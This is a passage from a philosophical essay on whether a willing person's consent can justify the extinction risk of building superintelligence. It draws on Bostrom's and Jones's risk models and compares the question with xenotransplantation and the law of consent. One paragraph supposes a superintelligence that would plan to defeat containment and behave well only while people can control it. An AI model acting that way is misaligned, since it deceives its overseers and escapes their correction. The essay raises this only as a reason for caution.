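| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the danger is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research works very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it barely works, people die while waiting for little improvement. If research achieves nothing, the best policy is to launch immediately even at a 95% risk, because that is still below the break-even figure of 97%. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström pointed out such cases in a reply to Bostrom. They follow from the assumptions, though the 3% discount rate is enough to reverse the conclusion at 95%.

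One assumption in the formula biases it towards launching early. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everybody the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. But deaths are concentrated among the old, and the yearly rate for the world is nearer 0.8%. The formula therefore overstates deaths in the first few years of waiting about threefold. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the formula favours launching at once whenever the risk is below 19%. With the real death rate, that threshold is about 6%.

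In Bostrom's analysis, discounting the future usually lengthens the best delay. Expecting life to become better as well as longer shortens it, but only up to a point, because someone who expects a wonderful future mostly wants to be sure of reaching it. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after engineers have a system capable of superintelligence, when they can study that system instead of guessing from weaker ones. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing the system widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can test the system during the pause, the best plan is to release it sooner if it passes and keep working on it if it fails.

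So a ban that ended once the danger had fallen could serve many people's own interest in a long life. Bostrom would answer that such a ban may not end, or may drive the work into secret programmes. Those are reasons to doubt that governments can manage a delay well, but they don't make a well-managed delay less valuable.

### Who gains from haste?

The best arrival date for superintelligence may differ from person to person. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want it sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. The old and the sick may not survive a delay, and the poor and the miserable have less to lose if the gamble fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom also finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

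Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. The people who gain most from haste are mostly badly off, so he also concludes that a prioritarian who counted only people now alive would launch earlier than someone who gave everyone's interests equal weight.

Bostrom calls the opposing view the "full cup". On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. The old would have little to gain from the gamble and the young could lose the decades that matter most, so a longer delay would be better. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with its present miseries, such as pain, loneliness and failing health, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life to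 spend the rest of it in excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but weaker evidence about whether they would want another thousand years.

His claim about the poor is weaker than his claim about the sick. In his model, everyone gets the same 1,400 years as soon as the launch succeeds. But after HIV drugs became routine in rich countries, they took years to reach most African patients, and treatments for ageing might spread just as unevenly. A poor farmer would face the danger immediately but might wait decades for the benefit.

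A person may also stand to benefit from fast AI development without wanting it. Emma Pierson, for example, would rather risk cancer than rush AI. Bostrom allows for this, noting that people may disagree about the danger or care about others besides themselves.

### Wealth and longer life in Jones's model

Superintelligence might make people much richer as well as healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction either benefit could justify.

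In Jones's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption, while growth gives them 10%, so they should keep using the AI. As people grow richer, they value their lives more, and the same risk becomes equivalent to losing a larger share of their consumption. They should switch the AI off when that share reaches 10%.

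How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists measure this on a scale where 1 means that each doubling of income is worth as much as the last. When Jones sets it at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and running a total extinction risk of one in three. When Jones sets it at 2, so that extra money loses its value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, its cost starts at 12% of consumption and they should never switch the AI on.

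His second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk of extinction at the start. AI still raises growth to 10%, from 2% without it, and it may also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The highest risks worth taking are these:

| How fast extra money loses its value | AI brings wealth only | AI brings wealth and doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Very slowly (1.01) | 35% | 57% |
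| Faster (2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth barely changes the cautious figures. At a setting of 3, infinite consumption beginning tomorrow would justify a risk of only 2.6%, because a person who already has everything money can buy gains nothing from more of it. Longer life isn't limited in this way. Jones describes lower mortality and existential risk as "in the same units", since a person would be risking years of life to gain more of them.

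Under the formula, doubling life expectancy would give a break-even risk of 50% if all years counted equally. Jones discounts the future by an effective 1% a year, which lowers the break-even risk to 25%, and extra wealth accounts for the rest of his 25–30%. Bostrom's figure is higher, at 97%, mainly because he assumes a far larger gain in lifespan and, in his simplest model, no discounting.

Jones, like Bostrom, expects poor people to accept more danger than rich ones. Jones's figures may be somewhat high, because Tom Houlden, in a 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma*, allowed the economy to keep growing without advanced AI and found that this weakens the case for accepting large risks. The difference between the two columns is the most useful result for judging the gamble, since it shows that a cautious person has little reason to risk death for riches but may have good reason to risk it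 for a much longer life.

### The Faust parameter and repeated risks

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this limit his "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge.

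Aaronson's 2% was the risk he would accept in return for knowledge, so it can't be compared directly with a break-even risk for longer life. Some readers also mistook it for his estimate of the danger. When asked for that estimate, he gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He gave a similar or perhaps higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

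Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses the term more broadly, to mean the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person finds acceptable. He says only that his own is well below the present danger, which he puts above 10%. He mainly warns against applying the limit to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for one new model, it would seem to be acceptable for the next, and for every rival company's models too. The chance of surviving n such releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. A company that accepted the man's 20% each time would reach that point at the fourth.

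This sum assumes that each release brings a new, independent danger. If every model instead shared one possible flaw that would either be fatal at the first release or never cause harm, the total risk would stay at 2% however many models followed. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since each new model is more capable than the last and can fail in ways its predecessors could not. Either way, a prudent person needs a limit on the total risk, not just on the risk from the next release.

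People who take a risk and gain a much longer life should also be more careful about taking it again, because they have far more to lose. A 2% chance of death reduces expected life by about ten months for someone with 40 years left, but by 28 years for someone whose life expectancy has already risen to 1,400 years.

### Children, humanity and fates worse than death

So far every calculation has counted only the years of the person choosing, but the neighbour's two children would die in the same disaster.

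Counting the whole family's years changes the break-even risk only slightly. If the mother can expect another 50 years and each of her two children 75, and success would give each of the three 1,400, the combined break-even risk is still 95%. Counting the children affects the timing more, because they are very unlikely to die next year, which gives a parent a stronger reason to wait for a safer launch.

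The same goes for a dying man who has grandchildren. In the earlier example, he has a 30% chance of dying this year, and launching now carries a 10% risk that a year's wait would remove. Suppose he values each grandchild's life as much as his own. With one grandchild, he should still prefer to launch now. With two, the choice is a tie, because launching now exposes three people to a 10% risk each to spare one of them a 30% risk, and with three he should wait.

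Bostrom replies that grandparents may want a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may want haste for the sake of their parents and grandparents, and he thinks these preferences might roughly cancel out. That could be true of a whole population, but it doesn't hold for the neighbour if her parents are healthy and her children are small. Many parents also refuse to take risks with a child's life that they would take with their own, and a formula that adds up years doesn't account for that.

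People may also care whether humanity survives, apart from what happens to anyone they know. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual has a 10% chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, and that this could lower the risks worth taking. Häggström raises a similar objection to Bostrom's "single-minded focus on people alive today". He finds it uncharacteristic because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism out of concern for the vast number of people who might live in the far future.

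Bostrom says in the paper that he is examining one perspective at a time and has left the interests of future generations for later work. He also accepts that people now alive may have preferences about those generations. This is a fair way to limit a paper, but it means the 97% figure is too high for anyone who would mind the end of humanity more than their own death.

A small change to the formula shows how much too high the break-even risk is. Let B be how bad the disaster is beyond the person's own death, measured in years of good life. The break-even risk becomes (L₁ − L₀)/(L₁ + B). If an average person thinks the end of humanity is worse than their own death by the equivalent of 1,400 good years of their life, their break-even risk falls from 97% to 49%. If they put the difference at 14,000 years, it falls to 9%.

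The same formula covers outcomes that are worse than death for the person choosing. Superintelligence might keep people alive in misery, or a small group might use it to rule everyone else permanently. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody, and he takes this as a reason to tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment, perhaps as high as 100%. This holds only if the survivors' lives would be worth living. If they would suffer, survival makes the gamble worse, and technology that could extend life to 1,400 years could make the suffering last that long.

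Bostrom also remarks that the risk in his formula could stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would pass the test if it gave the other 4% their 1,400 years, since 4% of 1,400 is 56 and the average person now has only 40 years left. For someone who didn't know which group they would be in, this is the same bet as a 96% risk of dying, but almost everyone would call such a launch an atrocity. Because the formula gives the same result in both cases, it measures only whether a bet is good for the person making it.

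By that measure, the man isn't being foolish. If superintelligence has a fair chance of curing him in time, he could accept a risk well above 20% and still expect to live longer. His neighbour isn't being foolish either, because she has time to wait for a safer launch and would be risking more than her own years.

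## What does medicine do when one patient's treatment endangers everyone?

Most treatments endanger only the patient who accepts them, but a xenotransplant, a transplant from an animal to a human, might endanger everyone else as well. A patient with a failing heart or kidneys could gain years of life from a pig's organ, but a virus in the organ could in principle adapt to humans and start a pandemic. The patient is in much the same position as the man with motor neurone disease, and everyone else is in the same position as his neighbour.

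Up to 22 Americans die each day waiting for a human organ, according to Bobier and Rodger in *Xenotransplantation Clinical Trials and Equitable Patient Selection*. Tim Andrews, a 66-year-old with diabetes, was on dialysis and waiting for a kidney. His doctors gave him a 9% chance of getting a human one within five years, and a 40% chance of dying or losing his place on the waiting list, according to Denner and Schmelzle (2026) in *Xenotransplantation*. In January 2025 surgeons in Boston gave him a kidney from a genetically modified pig, which kept him off dialysis for 271 days. He later received a human kidney, which made him the first patient to have a pig kidney as a bridge to a human one, according to Kuta (2026) in *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive*.

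### How a pig virus could start a pandemic

A retrovirus copies its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects. Long ago, some retroviruses infected the eggs or sperm of pigs' ancestors, and pigs have inherited the viral genes ever since. Each pig carries up to 60 copies of these genes, according to *Neutralizing Antibodies Against the Porcine Endogenous Retroviruses (PERVs)* (2025). Breeders can eliminate many other pig viruses by selecting uninfected animals or weaning piglets early, but neither method works for a virus that is part of the pig's DNA.

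People have lived beside pigs for thousands of years without any known harm from these retroviruses. A transplant gives the virus a much better chance of infecting someone, because living pig tissue stays in contact with human cells for months while drugs suppress the patient's immune system. Once inside a human cell, the virus might mutate or combine with a human virus and become able to spread between people, probably through blood or sex. HIV, a retrovirus that came from other primates, can go years without causing symptoms. If a pig retrovirus did the same, a patient could infect other people long before anyone noticed.

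The first step in this sequence is easy to produce in a laboratory. Researchers showed in the 1990s that pig retroviruses could infect human cells in a dish, and *Xenotransplantation Literature Update* (2026) describes an experiment in which the viruses infected human cells within 24 hours of contact. Nobody has observed the later steps. Some researchers worry more about unidentified viruses, because pigs are hard to screen for them.

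### Fritz Bach's call for a moratorium

In October 1997 the FDA halted all pig transplants because of the laboratory findings. According to *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion*, the suspension lasted five months, and researchers had to rewrite their consent forms, screen their animals and monitor their patients for infection before restarting their studies. Australia, the UK and several other countries also imposed moratoriums.

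The transplant surgeon Fritz Bach thought better screening was not enough. In *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation* (February 1998), Bach, Fishman and colleagues called for a halt to all human xenotransplants. Bach did so even though he studied xenotransplants himself and consulted for the drug company Novartis, as The Pharma Letter reported in *Moratorium In Xenotransplantation Urged* (1998). At a conference near Washington that Seachrist covered, he argued that the public needed a mechanism through which it could "offer its consent to the risk". He wanted a public debate about whether the transplants were in society's interest, and a national body to regulate them if they went ahead.

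Vaccination programmes protect the population, though a few individuals react badly to the vaccine. Bach and his colleagues described xenotransplantation as the inverse of immunisation because it may save an individual but puts the population at risk. People who support compulsory vaccination because the unvaccinated endanger others, as Jessica Flanigan does, therefore have a reason to restrict xenotransplants, however much they value a patient's freedom to choose.

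Other transplant researchers, including Sachs, Colvin and colleagues (1998), replied in letters headed *Xenotransplantation-caution, but no moratorium*. At the conference, Daniel Salomon of the Scripps Research Institute said he agreed with "everything in the Bach paper except the conclusion". He thought Bach was ignoring the successful public discussion that had already taken place. They were partly arguing about what counts as consent, since Salomon was satisfied with open discussion and Bach wanted the public to have a chance to refuse.

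### Robert Sparrow's argument from global consent

In a rich country, anyone's kidneys might fail and a pig's organ might then save them, so it is not quite fair to call xenotransplantation the inverse of immunisation there. People could accept the risk in return for a kind of insurance. In *Xenotransplantation, Consent and International Justice* (2009), the philosopher Robert Sparrow objected that most of the world would bear the risk without getting the insurance.

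1. People have a right to take part in any decision to risk their lives for someone else's benefit.
2. A new virus could spread across the world, so everyone alive has this right over xenotransplants.
3. No existing institution has the democratic authority to consent for everyone alive.
4. Hypothetical consent cannot fill the gap, because most people would probably refuse if someone asked them.
5. So surgeons should not perform xenotransplants under present conditions.

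Sparrow means a share in making the decision. Officials who hold hearings and then decide alone are still risking other people's lives without permission. A country also cannot consent for its neighbours, who are at risk because infected people cross borders. Patients from countries that forbid the transplants could have one abroad and bring an infection home.

The fourth step depends on who gains and who loses. Most people in poor countries could never afford an animal organ transplant, and they would gain more if the research money went into basic clinics. They would also suffer most in a pandemic, as they did with AIDS, because their weak health systems could not contain the virus or treat the sick. Sparrow's prediction that they would refuse is plausible, but it assumes that people vote only for their own benefit. Many might accept a tiny risk to save a stranger, as people do when they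 let an ambulance speed past.

### Martine Rothblatt's offer to the poor

Martine Rothblatt, an American entrepreneur and lawyer, had already tried to solve this problem in a 2004 book, *Your Life or Mine*. Rothblatt agrees that the whole world bears the risk and proposes giving everyone a reason to accept it. Doctors can only catch a new virus early if people everywhere can reach a clinic, so rich countries would extend basic health care to the billion people who lack it. A $13,000 tax on each xenotransplant would pay for this. Rich countries would also set aside some of the organs for patients in poor countries, chosen at random from those in medical need. Rothblatt argues that poor people would be better off on balance, so we may presume that they would consent.

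Sparrow accepts that people in poor countries would be better off if they received basic health care in exchange for accepting the risk from xenotransplants, and that they might well agree. Their consent would carry some weight if rich countries first provided the care as a matter of justice, and then offered a share of the organs. But providing the care only in exchange for accepting the risk would, in his view, exploit people's desperation, because rich countries helped to create the inequality and already owe the poor that care. He concludes that xenotransplants should wait until everyone has basic health care.

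This is a strong objection to the bargain, but if rich countries won't provide the clinics unconditionally, his position has the odd result that neither the poor nor kidney patients get the care they need. A more practical weakness is that the bargain would raise little money. Even 100,000 xenotransplants a year would bring in only $1.3 billion, or $1.30 for each of the billion people Rothblatt wants to reach.

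### The case for a ban

Two British legal scholars, Sara Fovargue and Suzanne Ost, argued in *When Should Precaution Prevail?* that governments should prohibit clinical trials of xenotransplants. They start from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says the state may restrict a competent adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. The state may therefore stop patients from accepting pig organs to protect the public, but not to protect the patients themselves.

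Mill was mainly concerned with definite harms, and nobody could say how likely a pandemic was. Fovargue and Ost therefore add the precautionary principle, under which a government may act against a serious and plausible danger before scientists have established how large it is. They argue that if uncertainty about the danger weakens the case for forbidding the transplants, uncertainty about the benefit also weakens the case for allowing them. When they wrote, no human had received a solid organ from a genetically engineered pig, and the longest a pig kidney had kept a monkey or ape alive in the studies they cite was 90 days. They also point to alternatives that endanger nobody else, such as better systems for human organ donation.

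Fovargue and Ost's argument is weakest where they say that even a very low probability of a pandemic would not make the transplants acceptable. Twenty-two deaths a day from the organ shortage come to about 8,000 a year. Suppose xenotransplants could prevent all of these but carried a one-in-5,000 chance each year of a pandemic that killed 40 million people, roughly as many as AIDS has. The expected deaths from a pandemic would then equal the deaths prevented. If the chance were one in a million, the transplants would prevent 200 times as many deaths as they would be expected to cause. Fovargue and Ost reply that an organ shortage harms a limited number of people, whereas a pandemic could stop a society from functioning. That justifies giving a pandemic extra weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring how unlikely one is.

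Their better point was that nobody knew whether the chance was one in 5,000 or one in a million. Sparrow noted that the only way to find out might be to take the risk.

### The transplants since 2022

Surgeons eventually went ahead with xenotransplants, and the patients since 2022 include these five. Most of the information comes from *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper on the History, Current Status* (Hawthorne, Pierson and colleagues, 2025). The association represents researchers in the field.

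| Date | Hospital | Organ | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | University of Maryland | Heart | Patient died after about two months; the heart carried a pig virus |
| September 2023 | University of Maryland | Heart | Patient died after 40 days |
| March 2024 | Massachusetts General | Kidney | Patient died after 52 days, probably of a heart problem; tests found no infection from the pig |
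| 2024 | NYU Langone | Kidney | Kidney failed after six weeks and surgeons removed it |
| January 2025 | Massachusetts General | Kidney | Kidney worked for 271 days; patient later received a human one |

American regulators approved the first clinical trials of pig kidneys in early 2025. Until then, surgeons had relied on special permission for individual patients, through routes such as the FDA's expanded access program.

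The virus in the first heart was porcine cytomegalovirus, a kind of herpesvirus, and it contributed to the death of the patient, David Bennett. The virologist Joachim Denner (2026), in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, blames an unsuitable screening test and says that adequate ones had existed since 2016. The virus multiplied in the pig heart but does not infect human cells, so Bennett could not have passed it on. The precautions were much less reassuring, because even in a closely watched transplant, the first of its kind, the screening missed a pig virus that researchers already knew to look for.

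The retroviruses that alarmed regulators in the 1990s have caused no known infection in a patient. A 1999 study looked for them in 160 people exposed to living pig tissue and found none. *What's Hot and What's New in Xenotransplantation From the Young Investigator Committee* (2026) reports no transmission in recent animal studies or early human cases. Genetic engineers can now disable every copy of the virus in a pig's DNA, as they did in the pig that supplied Andrews's kidney. Fovargue and Ost were right at the time they wrote that breeders could not get rid of these viruses.

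The worst fears now look less likely than they did in 1998, but the evidence is limited. No infections were found among 160 patients, but the true infection rate could still be almost 2% per patient, and many of those patients had only brief contact with pig tissue. Very few people have lived with a whole pig organ for more than a few months, and a retrovirus can stay hidden for years. The result supports continuing carefully with small numbers of patients, but not yet transplanting pig kidneys into everyone on the waiting list.

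### Watching patients and the people close to them

Regulators made up for some of this uncertainty by asking more of patients. American guidelines call for lifelong monitoring, blood and tissue samples that laboratories keep for 50 years, and an autopsy. Patients should never give blood, and neither should their "intimate contacts", who include sexual partners and anyone at home who shares their razor or toothbrush. Patients who want children should know that they might infect a partner or a baby. Sparrow thought governments might also need to restrict patients' travel, punish those who miss their tests and quarantine anyone infected, by force if necessary.

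A patient who accepts a pig organ also affects people who never signed a consent form. Some of them, such as partners and housemates, are at least few enough to ask. At the 1998 conference, the ethicist Harold Vanderpool asked whether researchers needed informed consent from these close contacts and from medical staff.

Lifelong monitoring also conflicts with a basic rule of research ethics, that volunteers may leave a study whenever they like. Some ethicists want xenotransplant patients to give up this right in advance. Denner sees no real conflict, because anyone with a transplanted organ needs drugs and check-ups for life, and a patient who stopped them would soon lose the organ and die. This argument is convincing for hearts, but a kidney patient can have the organ removed and return to dialysis, as Andrews did, and might still carry a virus from the organ.

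Regulators also limit who may receive the organs. FDA guidance generally reserves them for people with serious or life-threatening diseases who have no adequate alternative. One reason dates to a 1996 report in which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, said any risk to the public would be hard to justify unless the first transplants went to people who would otherwise die. Bobier and Rodger object that this places the burdens of an experiment on the sickest patients, whose desperation may weaken their consent. But the rule makes sense as protection for bystanders, because it allows a risk to the public only when a patient has a great deal to gain.

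### Did anyone ask the public?

Nobody obtained the public consent that Bach wanted. Hawthorne, Pierson and colleagues acknowledge that xenotransplants expose "the world's population to new risks" and that nobody has systematically consulted the public about the trials. They propose an international programme of forums, surveys and focus groups. It would let the public influence policy, but would give people no vote and no way to stop the transplants. It is partly meant to avoid a social media backlash that might delay the research. *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting in Geneva that again recommended public engagement. Some 40 specialists contributed to its recommendations, including Jay Fishman, who had signed Bach's call for a moratorium and now led the group on infectious disease.

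The closest thing to a global decision came in 2004, when the World Health Assembly, which includes almost every government, urged countries to allow xenotransplants only under effective national supervision. Sparrow could fairly reply that many of those governments are not democratic and that none asked its citizens. Countries also did not reliably follow the advice. Of the 12 where researchers carried out such procedures between 1995 and 2010, nine had no specific rules that met the international guidelines.

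Germany tried, on a very small scale, something closer to what Bach had in mind. Kögel and Marckmann (2020), in *Xenotransplantation challenges us as a society*, describe a conference at which 18 citizens spent three weekends questioning experts and debating. Most were sceptical at first but supported xenotransplantation by the end, provided that there were strict controls and plans for quarantine. They also thought it unacceptable to deny a patient the right to choose a pig organ. This is some evidence against Sparrow's prediction that people would refuse, though it comes from a rich country whose citizens could expect to receive the organs. The experts had also told them that the risk of infection was extremely low, so we can infer little about how they would have responded to a risk of 1%.

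In practice, medicine dropped the demand for everyone's consent and kept several weaker requirements. Governments stopped the transplants when the danger first became clear, although dying patients wanted them, and allowed them again once researchers could test for the virus. They then let surgeons operate on a few desperate patients at a time. Few people now seem to think that Tim Andrews or his surgeons wronged the rest of humanity. If they didn't, Bach and Sparrow asked for too much, at least where the risk is very small and researchers keep reducing it. The absence of a pandemic can't settle the matter by itself, because taking a risk can be wrong even when no harm follows.

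### Experiments that endanger people outside the study

Research ethics has a similar gap. Its rules grew out of abuses of experimental subjects, so they protect the people in a study much more than they protect everyone else. Ethicists faced this problem when researchers proposed to test Zika vaccines by deliberately infecting healthy volunteers. Zika is usually mild in adults, but it can severely damage the brain of a fetus, and it spreads through sex as well as mosquitoes. A volunteer's consent to a few days of fever would not cover the risk to a partner who might be pregnant.

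In February 2017 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health and the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research advised against starting such a study yet. The panel thought one could be ethical later, if researchers sufficiently reduced the danger to bystanders and the knowledge was valuable enough to justify the remaining risk. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University eventually infected volunteers with Zika, beginning with women who were not pregnant. As with xenotransplants, the volunteers' consent was not enough, and researchers had to wait until they could limit the danger to other people.

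The philosopher Nir Eyal and colleagues addressed the general problem in a 2018 article, "Risk to study nonparticipants: A procedural approach". As the title suggests, they wanted to settle such cases through a review process instead of a single fixed limit on risk. That suits a field whose dangers range from one infected partner to a pandemic. It also makes somebody responsible for thinking about bystanders, whom an ethics committee focused on the volunteers may overlook. But a good review can show only that a risk is reasonable, not that the people exposed to it have agreed.

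### How superintelligence differs from a pig kidney

If xenotransplants may go ahead without everyone's consent, a willing person could ask why superintelligence may not. One answer is that the risk is much larger. On the pessimistic figure used above, xenotransplants carry a one-in-5,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 40 million people, or about one person in 200. The neighbour's own chance of dying from it would then be one in a million a year. A 1% chance of extinction from superintelligence would make the neighbour's chance of dying 10,000 times as high. It also amounts to more than 80 million expected deaths, which is twice as bad as a xenotransplant that was certain to cause another AIDS pandemic, even before counting the loss of humanity's future.

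The possible benefit is also much larger. Xenotransplants might save thousands of Americans a year, whereas superintelligence might prevent most of the world's 62 million annual deaths. Someone who only adds up expected lives might therefore approve of both. But the regulators who allowed xenotransplants wanted the danger to each bystander to be remote, as well as a net gain in expected lives, and an extinction risk of 1% or more is not remote.

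Containment is also easier with pigs. *Logistics of clinical xenotransplantation* (2026) describes herds that live in sealed buildings with filtered air and sterilised food and water. Surgeons can treat one patient, wait for months, and remove the kidney if something goes wrong. If a virus did escape, doctors could trace contacts and isolate people. A superintelligence, unlike a virus, might plan ways to defeat attempts to contain it. AI companies can also begin with weaker systems and learn from their failures, but a system that behaves well while people can control it may not do so once they can't. The faulty test in Maryland did not harm the public, and researchers learned from it to screen more carefully, but a comparable mistake with superintelligence might kill everyone.

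The comparison favours the gamble in one respect. The neighbour will probably never need a pig kidney, but superintelligence might cure her and her children of whatever would otherwise kill them. Sparrow's complaint that most people would carry the risk and get nothing is therefore weaker against AI, provided the cures reach everyone. Companies could strengthen their case by guaranteeing this in advance, much as Rothblatt wanted to guarantee organs for the poor. They would then have to answer Sparrow's other objection. Many people still die of diseases that existing medicines can cure, and a company that offered them treatment only if they accepted a risk of extinction would be taking advantage of them.

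## Why can't one person's consent cover another person's risk?

A patient's consent turns what would otherwise be an assault into ordinary surgery. In her 1996 article "The Moral Magic of Consent", the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd observed that consent can also turn a trespass into a dinner party.

Philosophers often explain the moral effect of consent by treating it as a waiver. Everyone has a claim that other people not injure them or put them in serious danger, and other people have a duty to respect it. A patient who agrees to surgery gives up her claim against the surgeon for that operation, so he does not wrong her by cutting. Her consent does not change anyone else's claims, so the surgeon still may not operate on the patient in the next bed, who has not agreed.

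On this account, people can give up only what belongs to them. The owner of a ground-floor flat may let a builder knock down any wall that affects nobody else. If the wall holds up the flats above, his permission is not enough, however much he wants it gone. Similarly, the man with motor neurone disease can waive his own claim against a company that builds superintelligence, and the company would then not wrong him by endangering him. But he cannot waive the claims of his neighbour or her children.

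Human rights lawyers would put her claim under the right to life. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on the duty of states to regulate AI, starts from that right because it treats the others as derived from it. The man can appeal to the right to life too, and the article cites a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to improve health, but his right doesn't give him authority over hers.

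Adding volunteers doesn't help. If seven billion people waived their claims, the remaining billion would still have theirs. (Whether one refuser could then stop everybody else is a separate problem, since we all impose small risks on people who never agreed to them.)

### What the legal maxim covers

The legal maxim for the waiver is *volenti non fit injuria*, roughly "a willing person suffers no wrong." In the English case *Morris v Murray* (1991), two men spent an afternoon drinking, and one of them, who had drunk the equivalent of about 17 whiskies, then took the other up in his light aircraft. It crashed, killing the pilot and badly injuring the passenger, who sued the pilot's estate. The Court of Appeal rejected the passenger's claim because he had accepted an obvious danger. If the aircraft had come down on a house, the people inside could have sued, and the passenger's willingness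 to fly would not have defeated their claim.

A person can know about a danger without accepting it. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a workman drilled rock while a crane swung stones over his head. He knew that one might fall, and eventually one did. The House of Lords held that staying at work did not by itself mean he had agreed to bear the risk. Likewise, someone who refuses the risks of AI does not agree to them by reading about them and going on with her life, or by asking a chatbot for a recipe.

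The maxim also has limits for people who do consent. In most countries, a victim's consent is no defence to a charge of murder. But the law is far more tolerant of consent to a risk of death than of consent to death itself. Otherwise, it would have to forbid heart surgery and mountaineering. This limit therefore poses little problem for the man.

### If only volunteers were in danger

*Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, a post by shanzson quoting Roman Yampolskiy's arguments, reproduces an exchange from the podcast The Diary of a CEO. The host, Steven Bartlett, said he would refuse a drink that had a 1% chance of killing him, even for a billion dollars. Yampolskiy interrupted to say that the real case was worse because everyone would die, and added, "You don't get to make that choice for us."

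Different rules should apply to Bartlett's cup and Yampolskiy's cup. Suppose engineers could build superintelligence at a sealed base on the far side of the Moon, and knew that any disaster would kill only the people there. The man could join the other volunteers. His neighbour might think him reckless, but she would have no grounds to object on her own behalf. A government could stop him only for his own good, which is a poor reason to stop a competent adult. It might still want to check that nobody had pressured him and that he had made arrangements for any children, as it might before other dangerous adventures.

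The neighbour objects because the danger would reach her and she would have no way to leave. She can object on these grounds without opposing superintelligence itself or his taste for risk. Someone who thinks flying is too dangerous can take the train, and someone who distrusts a nuclear power station can move, though with some difficulty. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström quotes, thinks it inappropriate to speak of informed consent where a procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

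David Hume argued in 1748 against the theory that people consent to a government by remaining in its territory. In his example, a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not accept the captain's authority by staying there when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Someone who refuses the risk from a superintelligence has even less choice than Hume's passenger, because they have no way to leave the planet.

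### Surgery on eight billion patients

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery is partly a reply to Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy's 2023 *Nautilus* article, "Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette". Someone playing Russian roulette is healthy and can put the gun down. Bostrom's patient has advanced coronary artery disease and perhaps several months to live. His risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. He could die during bypass surgery, or it could give him many more years.

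Bostrom is right that doing nothing is not safe, so roulette is a misleading comparison in that respect. But the roulette player and the heart patient each risk only their own life.

In online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that his analysis could inform the choice regardless of who should make it. That is a reasonable defence of the calculations. Häggström still thinks it "shockingly elitist" to write a whole paper on when to launch superintelligence without mentioning consent.

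Some operations have exposed two patients to the same risk. In July 2003, surgeons in Singapore tried to separate Ladan and Laleh Bijani, 29-year-old Iranian twins joined at the head. The surgeons had warned them that one or both could die, but the sisters wanted separate lives and went ahead, and both died. Some people thought the surgeons should have refused, but at least each woman had agreed to her own risk.

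Suppose instead that Ladan had wanted the operation and Laleh had not. No reputable surgeon would have operated with only Ladan's consent, even if she understood the odds perfectly, had suffered more than Laleh, and Laleh too would probably have been happier afterwards. The surgeon could have tried to persuade Laleh, but if he failed, both sisters would have had to remain conjoined.

Bostrom compares humanity to one patient, which leaves out the disagreements among eight billion people. If they were all patients, each certain to die eventually, and a single operation would either cure them all or kill them all, they could not make up their minds as one patient can. Some would beg the surgeon to start, others would want to wait for a safer technique, and a few would not accept this surgeon at any odds. Many would never have heard of the operation, and a great many would be children. A surgeon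 who began anyway, on the grounds that the average patient could expect to gain, would be operating on people who had refused, which no surgeon would have done to Laleh.

### The driver who asks his passengers

Häggström opens his paper on the ethics of advanced AI with a thought experiment. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four of you. Häggström assumes that you are sane and would decline.

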